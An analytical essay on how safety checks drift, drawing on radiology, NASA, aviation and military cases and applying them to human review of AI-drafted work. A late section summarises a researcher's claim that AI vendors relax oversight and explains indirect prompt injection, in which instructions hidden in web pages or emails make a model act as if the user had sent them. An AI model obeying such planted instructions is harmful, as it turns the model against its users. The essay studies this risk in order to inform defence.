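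The radiology evidence is harder to interpret, although it looks more dramatic. *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) studied scans at a large American academic hospital, starting from 654 CT and MRI reports that contained errors, as AuntMinnie describes. Radiologists read an average of 46.58 scans on shifts with an error and 34.09 on shifts without one, according to Health Imaging's *Experts call for guidelines limiting interpretations during busy shifts*. In 84% of the errors, the radiologist had failed to see something. The hospital was considering a limit of 40 scans a day.

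That comparison can't by itself show that radiologists read scans less accurately on busy shifts. A shift with 46 scans has more opportunities for error than one with 34, even if the radiologist reads every scan equally well.

An earlier study avoids this problem by comparing scans instead of shifts. The researchers began with 564 scans that contained errors, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology*. They matched each one, where possible, with two error-free scans of the same type read by the same radiologist (Imaging Technology News, 2023). Errors were still more likely on busier shifts, with an odds ratio of 1.27 (1 would mean no association), but also when the radiologist had taken longer, with an odds ratio of 1.18. The researchers measured that time from the completion of the previous report, so it includes interruptions,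 and difficult scans take longer anyway. The study therefore supports a link between errors and workload, but not the idea that radiologists miss things because they spend too little time on each scan.

Radiologists seem to speed up over a reading session. Sian Taylor-Phillips and Markus Elze re-analysed six earlier experiments, and in four of them the time per case fell by between 9% and 23% during a session. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* notes that nobody yet knew whether this mattered for patients. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (Huhtanen et al., 2023) found no significant difference in errors between morning, evening and night shifts. With only 67 missed findings in 1,006 X-rays, however, the study could easily have failed to detect a modest difference.

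### How one reviewer might spend 400 minutes

An illustration with invented numbers shows what the trade-off can do to a single reviewer's work. The reviewer has 400 minutes a day to read documents drafted by an AI system, and 5% of the documents contain an error. If a document contains an error, reading it for t minutes gives

chance of catching the error = 1 − exp(−t/10)

This formula assumes that a reviewer who hasn't yet noticed an error is equally likely to notice it in each further minute of reading. The reviewer has a 63% chance of catching it within ten minutes and an 86% chance within twenty.

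| How the reviewer spends the day | Errors that arrive | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 20 documents, 20 minutes each | 1 | 0.14 |
| 40 documents, 10 minutes each | 2 | 0.74 |
| 40 documents, half read for 20 minutes and half unread | 2 | 1.14 |
| 400 documents, 1 minute each | 20 | 18.1 |

Doubling the number of documents multiplies the escaped errors by more than five. Twice as many errors arrive, and each is 2.7 times as likely to get past the reviewer. To keep the daily figure at 0.14 with 40 documents, the reviewer would need about 27 minutes for each, or 1,077 minutes in all, which is the work of nearly three people. (The other way to keep it there is for the AI system to make fewer errors.)

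The last row of the table shows why Hollnagel insists on a minimum of thoroughness. A reviewer who spends one minute on each document gets through 400 but catches fewer than one error in ten. Too much thoroughness also fails, because a reviewer who spent all 400 minutes on one document would not get to the other 19 or 39.

Reading all 40 documents quickly catches more errors here than reading half of them well. The first ten minutes on a document add 63 percentage points to the chance of catching an error, while a second ten minutes on the same document add only 23. But this assumes the reviewer can spot errors from the first minute. A long contract, or a change to a large software project, may take several minutes to understand before the reviewer can spot any. If that takes more than about five minutes per document, reading half of them well catches more errors. If it takes eight minutes,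 for example, skimming all 40 lets 1.64 errors through, while reading half lets through 1.30.

The formula may also overstate how much speed raises the risk of missing errors. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, a review for radiologists, cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate raises the risk of missed findings by 25%, compared with about 170% in the illustration. With the 25% figure, the reviewer who reads 40 documents would miss about 0.34 errors instead of 0.74. This is still two and a half times the figure for 20 documents, mainly because 40 documents contain twice as many errors.

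Even the faster reviewer, at ten minutes a document, lets no errors through on about 48% of days. The reviewer reads the same way on those days as on the others.

### An explanation that fits every outcome

A sceptic could complain that the principle explains any outcome, so no result seems able to count against it. If a reviewer misses an error, she was too efficient; if her queue grows, she was too thorough; and if the day goes well, she struck the right balance. Patient Safety Solutions, in an otherwise friendly review, called the principle "a great concept looking for a useful application" and expected it to help more with designing new processes than with explaining past events.

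Hollnagel answers that he is describing normal work, not proposing a causal law. The blog post *Failures and ETTO* (2006) quotes an early text in which he writes that people's adaptability is the reason for both their efficiency and their failures, though "never the cause". He attributes the failures to variation in working conditions. Namahn's *Erik Hollnagel*, a report on one of his lectures, adds that he would rather explain why people usually get things right.

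This is a fair answer, but if the trade-off isn't a cause, an investigator who writes that an accident happened "because of ETTO" has explained nothing. They still have to say which check became thinner, what made it thinner, and why that mattered on the day. Claims this specific can turn out to be false. Ibanez and Toffel could have found that inspectors were just as careful at the end of the day. For critical violations on visits that risked running late, they did find no evidence of a decline.

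The principle also allows the trade to go either way. People can give up efficiency to be more thorough, as the inspectors did after seeing a kitchen that had gotten worse. So the principle predicts drift only when combined with Rasmussen's gradients of cost and effort.

The rules are more informative when used before an accident. Hounsgaard goes through a planned workflow, asks which rules people are likely to use at each step, and then identifies the steps where they have to be thorough and need working conditions that allow it. She also cites a 2017 field study of prescribing in general practice, in which Suzanne Grant and Bruce Guthrie recommend that healthcare organisations examine where they favour efficiency and which of those stages are risky. A team that reviews AI outputs could do the same by deciding in advance which items a reviewer may approve because they look fine, and how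 many minutes the others need.

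## Why a weakened check gives no warning

When a reviewer shortens a check, the queue moves faster that same day, but an error is slightly more likely to escape. Most items contain no serious error, so on most days the short check and the full one give the same result. Heinrich's saw operator had skipped the push stick more than 1,500 times before he lost his thumb. When an error does escape, months may pass before it does any harm, and by then nobody may know which check missed it.

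Daily records show the time and wages spent on a thorough check, but its benefit is usually an accident that doesn't happen, which leaves no record. A manager who uses these records to compare it with a weaker check will see that the weaker check clearly saves time and money, with no sign of a loss.

Marais and Leveson illustrate the effect of delay with a ship in a narrow channel. The ship takes time to respond to the rudder, so a helmsman under stress may think that nothing is happening and turn the rudder further. The ship then swings too far. Someone who cuts back on checking, sees no rise in accidents and cuts back again makes a similar mistake.

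After the loss of Columbia, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues simulated this delay in NASA's space shuttle programme in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (2005). Budget cuts and pressure to launch reduce safety work, but accidents usually take years to follow. In the meantime, people become confident that the cuts did no harm, which makes the next cut easier to justify. In the simulation, risk rises gradually without anyone noticing. Dulac and colleagues concluded that a programme needs its most careful safety examination when it seems to be going very well.

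They then built a larger model from interviews with current and former NASA employees, accident reports and books. In one scenario, they increased the share of work that NASA gave to contractors. Risk hardly changed until NASA could no longer oversee the contractors and fit their work together, and then it rose steeply. A pattern like this would make it hard to find the limit by cutting a little at a time and watching the results. The steep rise depends on the model's assumptions, however, and doesn't show that NASA's actual risk behaved this way.

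### How the other layers hide a weak one

Rasmussen argued that defence in depth makes the problem worse. If someone takes a shortcut that breaks one of a system's protective layers, the others still hold, so neither that person nor anyone else sees an immediate effect.

The danger of a shortcut depends on what other people have done, as it did with the Herald's lowered bow and open doors. A programmer may skim a pull request, trusting the automated tests to catch anything serious, without knowing that a colleague switched off half of them because they were slow. The colleague may have been counting on reviewers to read the code carefully.

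Cost pressure also tends to affect all the layers at once. Each team can see what it would save by doing less, but sees no harm from the cuts it has made. Rasmussen concludes that when this pressure dominates, the defences are likely to "degenerate systematically through time". His argument undermines a common reason for trusting several layers, that they are unlikely to fail together. Multiplying their failure rates gives the chance that they all fail only if the failures are unrelated, and a tight budget can weaken every layer in the same year.

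The argument applies to people who judge safety by final outcomes. Someone who tests a layer separately can still find that it has failed, as a householder can by pressing the test button on a smoke alarm. Rasmussen writes, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." An organisation that measures only accidents will learn very little about its checks while accidents are rare.

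### Two checks that each relax a little

In a hypothetical example, two people independently review each output of an AI system, and each catches 90% of the serious errors that reach them. The first misses 10%, and the second misses 10% of those, so 1% get through. If each relaxes to 70% because the other is there, the first misses 30%, the second misses 30% of those, and 9% get through.

Suppose also that serious errors arrive at random, on average once a month. Then

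chance of no escaped error in m months = exp(−m × share of errors that get through)

| Share of errors each reviewer catches | Errors that get through both | Average time between escapes | Chance of no escape in 6 months | Chance of no escape in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 1% | 100 months | 94% | 79% |
| 90% and 70% | 3% | 33 months | 84% | 49% |
| 70% and 70% | 9% | 11 months | 58% | 12% |

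The risk has risen ninefold, but the chance of a clean six months has only fallen from 94% to 58%. So the first six months after the change will probably look just like the six months before it.

A clean record is still some evidence that reviewers have not slipped. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that both reviewers are still at 90% or that both have slipped to 70%. Six months without an escape should lower the manager's probability that they have slipped from 50% to 38%. At least one escape in that time should raise it to 88%. Two clean years would lower it to about 13%, which is fairly reassuring, but only if the reviewers have worked the same way throughout. If they relaxed in the last few months, most of that record reflects how they used to work.

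The table also shows that the effect of one reviewer's shortcut depends on whether the other has taken one too. When the first reviewer relaxes, the share of errors that get through rises by 2 percentage points, from 1% to 3%. When the second relaxes by the same amount, the share rises by another 6 points, to 9%, and neither reviewer could discover this difference from their own work.

Counting the errors reviewers catch doesn't help much either. Out of every 100 serious errors, the careful pair catches 99 and the relaxed pair 91, a drop of only 8%. The second reviewer's count rises from 9 to 21 because the first misses more. A reviewer who finds more than twice as many errors could easily believe that the check has improved.

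The time saved is much easier to see. Under the formula used earlier for reading documents, a reviewer needs 23 minutes for a 90% chance of catching an error and 12 minutes for a 70% chance, so dropping to 70% saves each reviewer 11 minutes per item. But the two reviewers now spend 24 minutes in total and miss 9% of errors, while one careful reviewer would spend 23 minutes and miss 10%. Two people still approve each item, though together they provide little more protection than one of them used to.

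Real checks could let more than 1% of errors through even at the start if the two reviewers tend to overlook the same things, as an AI reviewer may when it shares the author's faults.

Minor errors could give more warning of a weakened check. The same reviewers probably catch these too, and there may be 30 a month. If reviewers catch the same percentage of minor errors as serious ones, before and after the check weakens, escaped minor errors would rise from about one every three months to nearly three a month, and somebody would probably notice. This works only if people record minor errors and treat them with the same care as serious ones. Food inspectors who wanted to finish on time cited fewer minor violations, with no clear change for critical ones, so a rise in escaped minor errors could be a false alarm. Reviewers might also keep fixing spelling mistakes but stop checking the calculations,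 and then serious errors could escape without a rise in minor ones.

### Whether a second checker makes the first less careful

The illustration assumes that people relax because someone else is also checking. Marais and Leveson make a similar argument about designers, who may be less motivated to find and remove their errors if they believe a backup will limit the effects. The backup can also hide those errors until something catastrophic happens.

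Marais and Leveson describe an American Air Force system with a relief valve, which an operator opened to keep the pressure from getting too high, and a second valve in case the first failed. One day the operator sent the command to open the first valve, and two indicator lights came on to show that it was open, but it was still closed. The operator therefore had no reason to use the second valve, and the system exploded. Investigators found that the lights showed only that power was reaching the valve. According to Marais and Leveson, having two valves had made the engineers so confident that they saw no need to examine the wiring.

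The case shows that a backup can be useless if nobody knows when to use it. It is weaker evidence that having a backup makes people less careful, because the engineers might have neglected the wiring even with a single valve, and an explanation given after the explosion can't rule that out.

The Danish spine centre is closer to a case of one person checking after another. Its physicians skipped the scans partly because others had already checked, but they might have skipped them anyway to meet their same-day target. People do give the other checker as a reason for doing less, but neither case shows how much less careful it makes them. To test this directly, researchers could give the same items to two groups, tell only one that a second person will check afterwards, and compare how many errors each group misses.

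A second check can be worth having even if it makes the first reviewer less careful, so the size of the effect matters. Suppose a careful reviewer working alone catches 90% of errors, and the organisation adds a second reviewer who catches 70%. The pair catches more errors than the careful reviewer did alone unless the first reviewer's catch rate falls below about 67%. Below that point, the organisation would be paying two people to catch fewer errors than one did before, but a small loss of care would leave most of the benefit.

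Rasmussen thought that when designers widen a safety margin, people will very likely adapt and use it up, and he mentions radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. Safety then depends on how much room people have to recover once something goes wrong. If the improvement has made that room smaller, or made the loss of control more sudden, the system may end up less safe than before. For a reviewer, the room to recover might be the time between approving an output and the output taking effect. If an organisation adds a second check and then removes that delay because the outputs now seem safer, any error that passes both checks becomes harder to undo.

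### What people learn when nothing goes wrong

A team that has relaxed its checks and seen no problems for six months has to decide what to conclude from that. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, studied a simple version of this problem with 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Each student made three choices, each between two options. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two buttons, one for each option, and each press showed an outcome drawn at random from that option. They could press as often as they liked before choosing which option to play for real money.

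One of the choices, between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, resembles the decision to skip a check. The gamble loses slightly more on average (3.2 points). Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had to learn the odds by pressing buttons.

The difference had a lot to do with how often the students happened to see the large loss. In the button group, 12 of the 25 students had seen it less often than its probability implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Six of the other 13 took it.

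Students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per choice, or about seven times for each option. Someone who tries a 10% risk seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Averaged over the six choices, 78% of the students in the button group saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Students also gave more weight to what they had seen last. The second half of their presses predicted 75% of their final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A reviewer who remembers a serious error from three years ago may still be guided mainly by the last few months.

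Other researchers disagreed about the cause. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar suggested in 2006 that it was sampling error, because people who draw small samples often don't see the rare event. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error isn't the full explanation. Sampling error alone would be enough to cause trouble for a team with a clean record, since the team may not have seen the failure yet. But the cause affects what would help. Telling the team the true error rate should largely fix the problem if it comes only from small samples, but if people also give too little weight to rare events they have seen, a few bad experiences won't be enough to correct them.

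The experiment differs from real safety work in at least two ways. Its rare outcomes had probabilities between 2.5% and 20%, while serious accidents are usually much rarer, which makes a misleading sample more likely. The 32-point loss was also worth 64 cents, and people may be more careful when somebody could die.

People can judge a near miss much as they judge a success, even though it should give them better information about what could go wrong. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define near misses as events in which chance played a part in preventing a failure. They first asked students, and NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and significantly differently after a failure.

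In further experiments, people who had information about a near miss made riskier choices than people who didn't. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave only the near-miss group an extra paragraph after the failure data.

Feeling safer could be partly sensible. The manager in the illustration should become a little less worried after six clean months, and a near miss is also an occasion when the failure didn't happen. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and found that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If so, asking a team to estimate its error rate might not reveal that it has become more relaxed about the risk.

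The same researchers, with Matthew Cronin, later found a similar effect with hurricanes. ASIS's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) describes one of their experiments, in which about 100 people, many of them business students, decided whether to buy flood insurance for a new home. One group knew nothing about earlier storms, another learned of a near miss the previous year, and a third of near misses in each of the past three seasons. Across the studies, both professional risk experts and the general public took fewer precautions if they knew of near misses, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*.

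The effect depends on the kind of near miss. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley report that people who heard about a near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard nothing or people who heard about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. The harmless near miss made them more optimistic but didn't change their general willingness to take risks. Dillon explains on PreventionWeb, a disaster-prevention website, that people can take any near miss as evidence that a threat is serious or that it is irrelevant.

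People in the hurricane experiments at least knew that a storm had come close. Someone who skims an AI-drafted contract that happens to be sound has had no near miss, and learns only that skimming was faster. If the contract contains an error that a colleague catches later, the first reviewer has had a near miss but may never hear about it.

Even when people notice near misses, they may not report them. Marais and Leveson give an example from American aviation. Pilots filed three times as many reports of near-collisions once the regulator promised not to prosecute those who came forward. After it withdrew that promise, reports fell to about a sixth. The actual number of near-collisions is very unlikely to have fallen that much, so most of the drop must have come from pilots not reporting them.

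## How a departure from the rule becomes the normal way of working

People don't always report a near miss, sometimes because they fear punishment, but also because they may no longer see anything unusual in it. They report events that depart from what they consider normal, so when their idea of normal shifts, the same event stops seeming worth reporting.

Somebody departs from a rule for a decent reason, nothing bad follows, and colleagues start to treat the exception as the normal way of working. When somebody proposes a further exception, it looks small because they compare it with current practice, although it may be far from the original rule.

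Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board, after a mechanism in its tail failed. A motor tilted the horizontal part of the tail by turning a long screw, called a jackscrew, in a nut. Without enough grease, the screw wore away the thread inside the nut. In *Why we need new accident models*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker traces how the scheduled time between greasings grew.

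| Year | Flight hours between greasings | Compared with the previous interval | Compared with the original 300 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | 300 to 350 | | |
| 1985 | 700 | 2.3 times | 2.3 times |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 1.4 times | 3.3 times |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 1.2 times | 4 times |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 1.3 times | 5.3 times |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | 1.6 times | 8.5 times |

No step after 1985 lengthened the interval by more than about 60%. A maintenance committee asked to go from 300 hours to 2,550 in one step would probably have wanted a lot of evidence.

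The airline also measured wear in the thread less often, going from about every 2,500 flight hours to every 9,550, and the regulator agreed. Dekker points out that before 1985, staff could have reported a missed measurement at 2,500 hours as an incident, but by 1996 they could not, because the scheduled interval was almost four times as long.

Dekker writes that "no rules were violated", which may be true of the intervals but is harder to accept for the whole case. Investigators found no sign that anyone had greased the jackscrew adequately at the last scheduled time, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. The airline also measured wear with a home-made tool that fell far short of the manufacturer's specifications. Still, the long interval made a missed greasing more dangerous, because missing one on the original schedule would have left the part without fresh grease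 for only about 600 hours.

A team that reviews AI-drafted documents could drift in the same way. Suppose it starts at ten minutes a document and will accept any change that cuts the current time by no more than a fifth. Five cuts of a fifth, each followed by a month or two with no apparent problems, bring the time down to about 3.3 minutes. Under the formula used earlier, the chance of catching an error falls from 63% to 28%, although no single cut lowers it by more than about 8 percentage points. If the team had compared each proposal with the original ten minutes, it would have rejected the second one.

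### The O-rings on the space shuttle

In *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how she arrived at the best-known name for this process, the normalization of deviance. She was studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first.

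Vaughan had chosen the case as an example of misconduct. The official inquiry had described managers who broke NASA's rules to keep to a launch schedule. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined the three most controversial of these alleged violations and found that the managers had followed the rules. She dropped her hypothesis and began to reconstruct every decision about the boosters from 1977 onward.

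The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident set out much of that history in its 1986 report. Neither NASA nor Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. Flights and tests then showed one problem after another, and each time engineers had a reason to continue.

| When | What they found or decided | Why they kept flying |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a main ring on the second flight | Thiokol blamed holes in the putty that shielded the ring, tested how workers packed it, and later changed the putty |
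| December 1982 | NASA accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint flexed under pressure | A similar joint with only one ring had worked on the Titan rocket, and the tests looked good |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged two main rings on one flight | Thiokol calculated the worst possible damage, and a ring with slightly more damage still sealed in the laboratory |
| 1985 | After extensive damage on one flight, managers imposed a "launch constraint" | They reviewed the problem before each later flight that year and signed a waiver |

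The 1984 decision shows most clearly how a standard can move. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated damage still held at 3,000 pounds per square inch. Engineers now had a number to compare the damage with, and they took anything below it as evidence that they understood the problem. A few years earlier, any damage would have meant that the joint wasn't working as designed.

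Vaughan found the same sequence in launch after launch. Engineers discovered damage and treated it as a sign of possible danger. They analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. When the next shuttle returned safely, that decision became a precedent for the following launch.

The damage meanwhile became more common. The Commission's flight-by-flight record lists erosion, escaped gas or heat marks on seals in 2 of the first 9 flights and in 12 of the next 15. (The boosters from one early flight sank, so nobody could inspect them.) A prelaunch leak test may have caused some of the damage. Technicians pumped air into the joints, and in 1984 they raised the standard pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol concluded that the higher pressure was making more holes in the putty, and that these holes let jets of hot gas reach the rings.

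Some of what angered the commissioners was ordinary NASA procedure. Engineers had to decide whether each remaining risk was acceptable, and the phrase "acceptable risk" on a chart showed that they had done so. One commissioner, the physicist Richard Feynman, saw the phrase on the booster charts and compared the decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan found it on the charts for other shuttle parts too. Similarly, a launch constraint at NASA called for an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that the review had allowed an exception. The commissioners assumed that a constraint grounded the shuttle and that managers who waived it were ignoring it.

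Vaughan gives three causes for the pattern. As engineers and managers repeatedly analyzed the joint, they came to share the belief that it was safe enough. They also worked in what she calls a "culture of production", in which everyone expected tight budgets and deadlines, so compromises between cost and safety seemed normal. One booster manager told her he spent far more time on parachutes than on the O-rings, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea.

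Her third cause is "structural secrecy", meaning that the organisation's layers obscured how serious the problem was, even though everyone knew about the damage. At the lowest level of the pre-launch review, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the time the material reached the top, it had shrunk to two pages and was given ten minutes.

Her finding that people conformed to the rules doesn't account for everything the Commission found. The 1981 damage was the deepest ever found on a main ring in that type of joint on a recovered booster. Yet staff left it out of the top-level review before the next flight and didn't give it a tracking number, as they did for other problems.

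Not everyone inside accepted the new standard. In a July 1985 memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to his vice president about the "mistakenly accepted position" of flying "without fear of failure" while engineers studied the erosion. Vaughan argues that Boisjoly's warning of "catastrophe" sounded less alarming at NASA than it does to outsiders, because the word was an official category that covered more than 700 shuttle parts. That may explain why managers didn't react more strongly, but Boisjoly had still recognised the accepted position as a mistake six months before the accident.

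The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers objected to it because of the cold. The joint was at about 31°F when Challenger took off, and the lowest temperature on any earlier flight had been 53°F. On that flight, soot had passed a main O-ring and heat had reached the backup. But gas had also passed main O-rings at 75°F, and the engineers didn't have enough data to persuade the managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

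By then, damage to a ring was no longer enough reason to stop a launch. The engineers who opposed this launch had to show that the cold would make the damage worse. Some of their own charts weakened their case, and they had also written the earlier assessments that found the damage acceptable.

### Two helicopters over Iraq

The shuttle's engineers and managers shared a mistaken belief. In a second well-known case, the groups involved had stopped sharing one.

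On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were enforcing a ban on Iraqi flights, and their pilots mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones. A US radar plane was controlling both the fighters and the helicopters. According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, that day's flight orders gave no details of the helicopters' trip, and the controller on the radar plane did not tell the fighter pilots about it.

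Scott Snook, an Army officer who had been a victim of friendly fire, studied the case in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). He attributes it to practical drift, the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". His account has four stages, which he calls designed, engineered, applied and failed.

Planners design an operation's initial procedures for the worst case, when many groups have to coordinate closely. On most days, though, the groups hardly depend on one another, and many of the rules seem like wasted effort. Each group therefore adapts its practice to its own work, a process called practical drift. The adapted practices can work well for years. The failure comes when the groups suddenly depend on one another, and each follows its own practice while assuming that the others still follow the written rules.

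Under the written plan, fighters were to search the zone over Iraq before other aircraft entered it. But helicopter crews had become used to flying in first, and they used a different radio frequency from the fighters. This did no harm as long as the helicopters and fighters stayed out of each other's way.

Drift explains only part of the accident. The accident also depended on the fighter pilots misidentifying two friendly helicopters by sight, and investigators found mistakes by almost everyone from the commander of the operation down. Snook's account offers a reason why so many safeguards were weak on the same morning, even though each group thought its own way of working was sound.

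The old rule can also be dangerous because it stays on paper after people stop following it. A company handbook may say that a person reads every AI-drafted letter, long after the staff have started reading only the unusual ones. Another department may then drop a check of its own because it relies on the handbook.

### Violations that everyone puts up with

Snook's account leaves open whether drift ever stops by itself. *Violations and migrations in health care* (Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues, 2006) argues that it can. In its model, violations, defined as deliberate departures from standard procedure, can spread and lead to harm, but they can also become less common. René Amalberti, a French physician and safety researcher, uses the term "borderline tolerated conditions of use" for the zone outside the rules where staff work with their supervisors' tacit consent.

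Amalberti and colleagues think that organisations can manage violations but not eliminate them, because people use them to adapt to changing conditions. They suggest that violations may even be a sign of high safety, since people can only violate rules and safeguards that exist. A clinic with fifty prescribing rules will have more violations than a clinic with two, and may still be safer. The number of violations is therefore a poor measure of how close an organisation is to the boundary of safe operation.

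The people in this account know that they are breaking a rule, whereas most of Vaughan's engineers thought they were following one. Reviewers of AI outputs could be in either position. A reviewer who approves a document unread, against company policy, knows they are breaking a rule. But if the company has changed its policy to checking one document in ten, a reviewer who leaves the other nine unread is following the rules.

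### What pushes the standard

Rasmussen attributed drift mainly to pressure to reduce cost and effort. The later authors accept that this pressure exists but disagree about how much of the drift it explains.

Vaughan found that the engineers agreed with the managers throughout the years of damage. This counts against a simple economic explanation, in which managers knowingly traded safety for the schedule, because the engineers would probably have objected to such a trade. In her account, economic pressure had its effect earlier, by shaping what both groups regarded as a normal compromise. In Rasmussen's terms, the pressure moved the perceived boundary as well as the operating point, so people could work closer to the real boundary without feeling that they had given anything up.

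Snook's explanation depends even less on money, since the crews over Iraq were not competing for customers. They saved effort by dropping rules that seemed pointless, which fits Rasmussen's gradient toward least effort. But the danger came from the mismatch between groups, because practices that are safe on their own can be deadly in combination. Rasmussen had made a similar point about the Herald, where people in different departments could not see how their choices combined.

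*Drifting into failure* (Dekker, 2013) puts more weight on complexity and lists five features of drift: scarcity and competition, small steps, sensitivity to small differences in starting conditions, technology that behaves unexpectedly, and bodies meant to protect safety that contribute to the failure. The jackscrew illustrates the last feature, since committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators worked out the longer maintenance intervals.

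His main example is the Gaussian copula, a formula banks used before the 2008 financial crisis to estimate how likely loans were to fail together. It reduced that risk to a single number. Once investors, rating agencies and regulators relied on the number, they no longer felt a need to examine the mortgages behind it, and a firm that refused to use it risked losing business to those that did. An organisation that checks a confidence score instead of reading AI outputs would be making a similar substitution.

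Dekker is closer to Rasmussen than some summaries suggest. He locates the "major engine of drift" in the conflict between production and protection, and he quotes Rasmussen on cost pressure with approval. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* exaggerates the distance between them by presenting Dekker as holding that drift can happen without anyone feeling excessive pressure. Dekker does go further than Rasmussen in denying that anyone inside a complex system can see the whole of it, whereas Rasmussen had hoped to make the real boundary visible to the people working near it.

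Complexity helps to explain why nobody notices drift, but it gives no reason for the changes to go mostly in one direction. If people simply couldn't foresee the effects of their decisions, some greasing intervals should have become shorter by chance. At Alaska Airlines every change lengthened the interval or left it alone, and each longer interval saved time and money. For cases like that, Rasmussen's gradients are still needed. The Black Hawk case is different, because practices that wander apart in any direction can produce a mismatch. (Critics also object that all these accounts begin with a known accident and work backward.)

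### Trust in AI products

The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in 2025 that companies building AI products are going through the same process. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the core of the argument in his blog post *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025).

Rehberger writes that companies treat the outputs of language models as reliable and safe, although the models do not follow instructions consistently. An attacker can make this problem worse through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The model may then follow them as if they came from the user. Yet more and more products let a model's output trigger actions with real consequences, and most of the time this goes well. Rehberger argues that companies then relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last time", and mistake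 the absence of a successful attack for security.

A clean record is much weaker evidence of safety from attackers than of safety from ordinary mistakes. If nothing else changes, ordinary mistakes will probably occur at about the same rate next month as last month, so a clean record is some evidence that they are rare. An attacker may not have tried yet, and can repeat a method as soon as it works.

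In the quoted passages, Rehberger describes a general trend among vendors, but he gives no figures for how much human oversight their products once had or how much of it vendors have removed. He does not show that they removed it because of past success. A company might also drop a check because it was expensive, or because a newer model made fewer mistakes. Some products may never have had a stricter standard to depart from.

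Willison worried that nobody would act because there had been no headline-grabbing case of prompt injection causing real economic harm. The lack of such a case fits Rehberger's account, because drift causes no accidents until the safety margin is gone. It could also mean that the products were safe enough for the way people were using them.

Vaughan could tell such explanations apart at NASA because she had access to more than 122,000 pages of its documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews, which let her trace the reasons for successive decisions. To do a comparable study of an AI company, a researcher would need each version of its rules for human review, the reason it recorded for each change, and evidence of what it knew about errors at the time.

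Vendors can also change normal practice faster than an airline could. Users already change their own approval settings as they gain experience, but when a vendor stops asking for approval by default, it changes normal practice for all its new customers at once. Those customers never see the earlier rule, so they take the exception to be normal.

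## How well the evidence supports the drift account

Most of the evidence for drift comes from reconstructions, which start from a disaster and work back to the decisions behind it. The rest comes from simulations and a few studies that followed organisations or work groups over time.

A good reconstruction can show that drift happened at least once, and how. The NASA documents Vaughan studied, for example, show engineers accepting a little more damage after each flight. But a reconstruction can't show how common drift is, or how often it ends in an accident. Morrison and Wears's simulation can't either, because it tests Rasmussen's reasoning, not real organisations. To find out whether cost pressure usually moves organisations toward the safety boundary, researchers have to choose which organisations to follow before they know the outcomes.

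### Cases that researchers chose because they ended badly

In *On the Edge*, a study of American nuclear plants, Marcus and Nichols (1999) complained that nearly all earlier research had looked at notorious accidents or at organisations famous for their reliability. Researchers had studied whichever kind of case matched their view on whether accidents were inevitable.

Their own paper includes a table of four disasters: Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. They find neglected warnings and a tightening budget in each. NASA's Marshall centre, for example, had cut its quality-control staff from 615 to 88. But the table leaves out the many organisations that have tight budgets and neglect warnings without ever having a disaster.

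The greasing intervals at Alaska Airlines show how misleading it could be to study only airlines that crashed. Alaska Airlines lengthened its interval five times in a row. Suppose 320 airlines each change their interval five times, and each change is equally likely to lengthen or shorten it. About 10 of them will lengthen it every time by chance. If long intervals cause crashes, those 10 are more likely to crash than the others, and an investigator who reads their records will find a steady drift that no pressure produced. The money Alaska Airlines saved is a reason to suspect pressure there, but confirming it would require examining the intervals at airlines that didn't crash.

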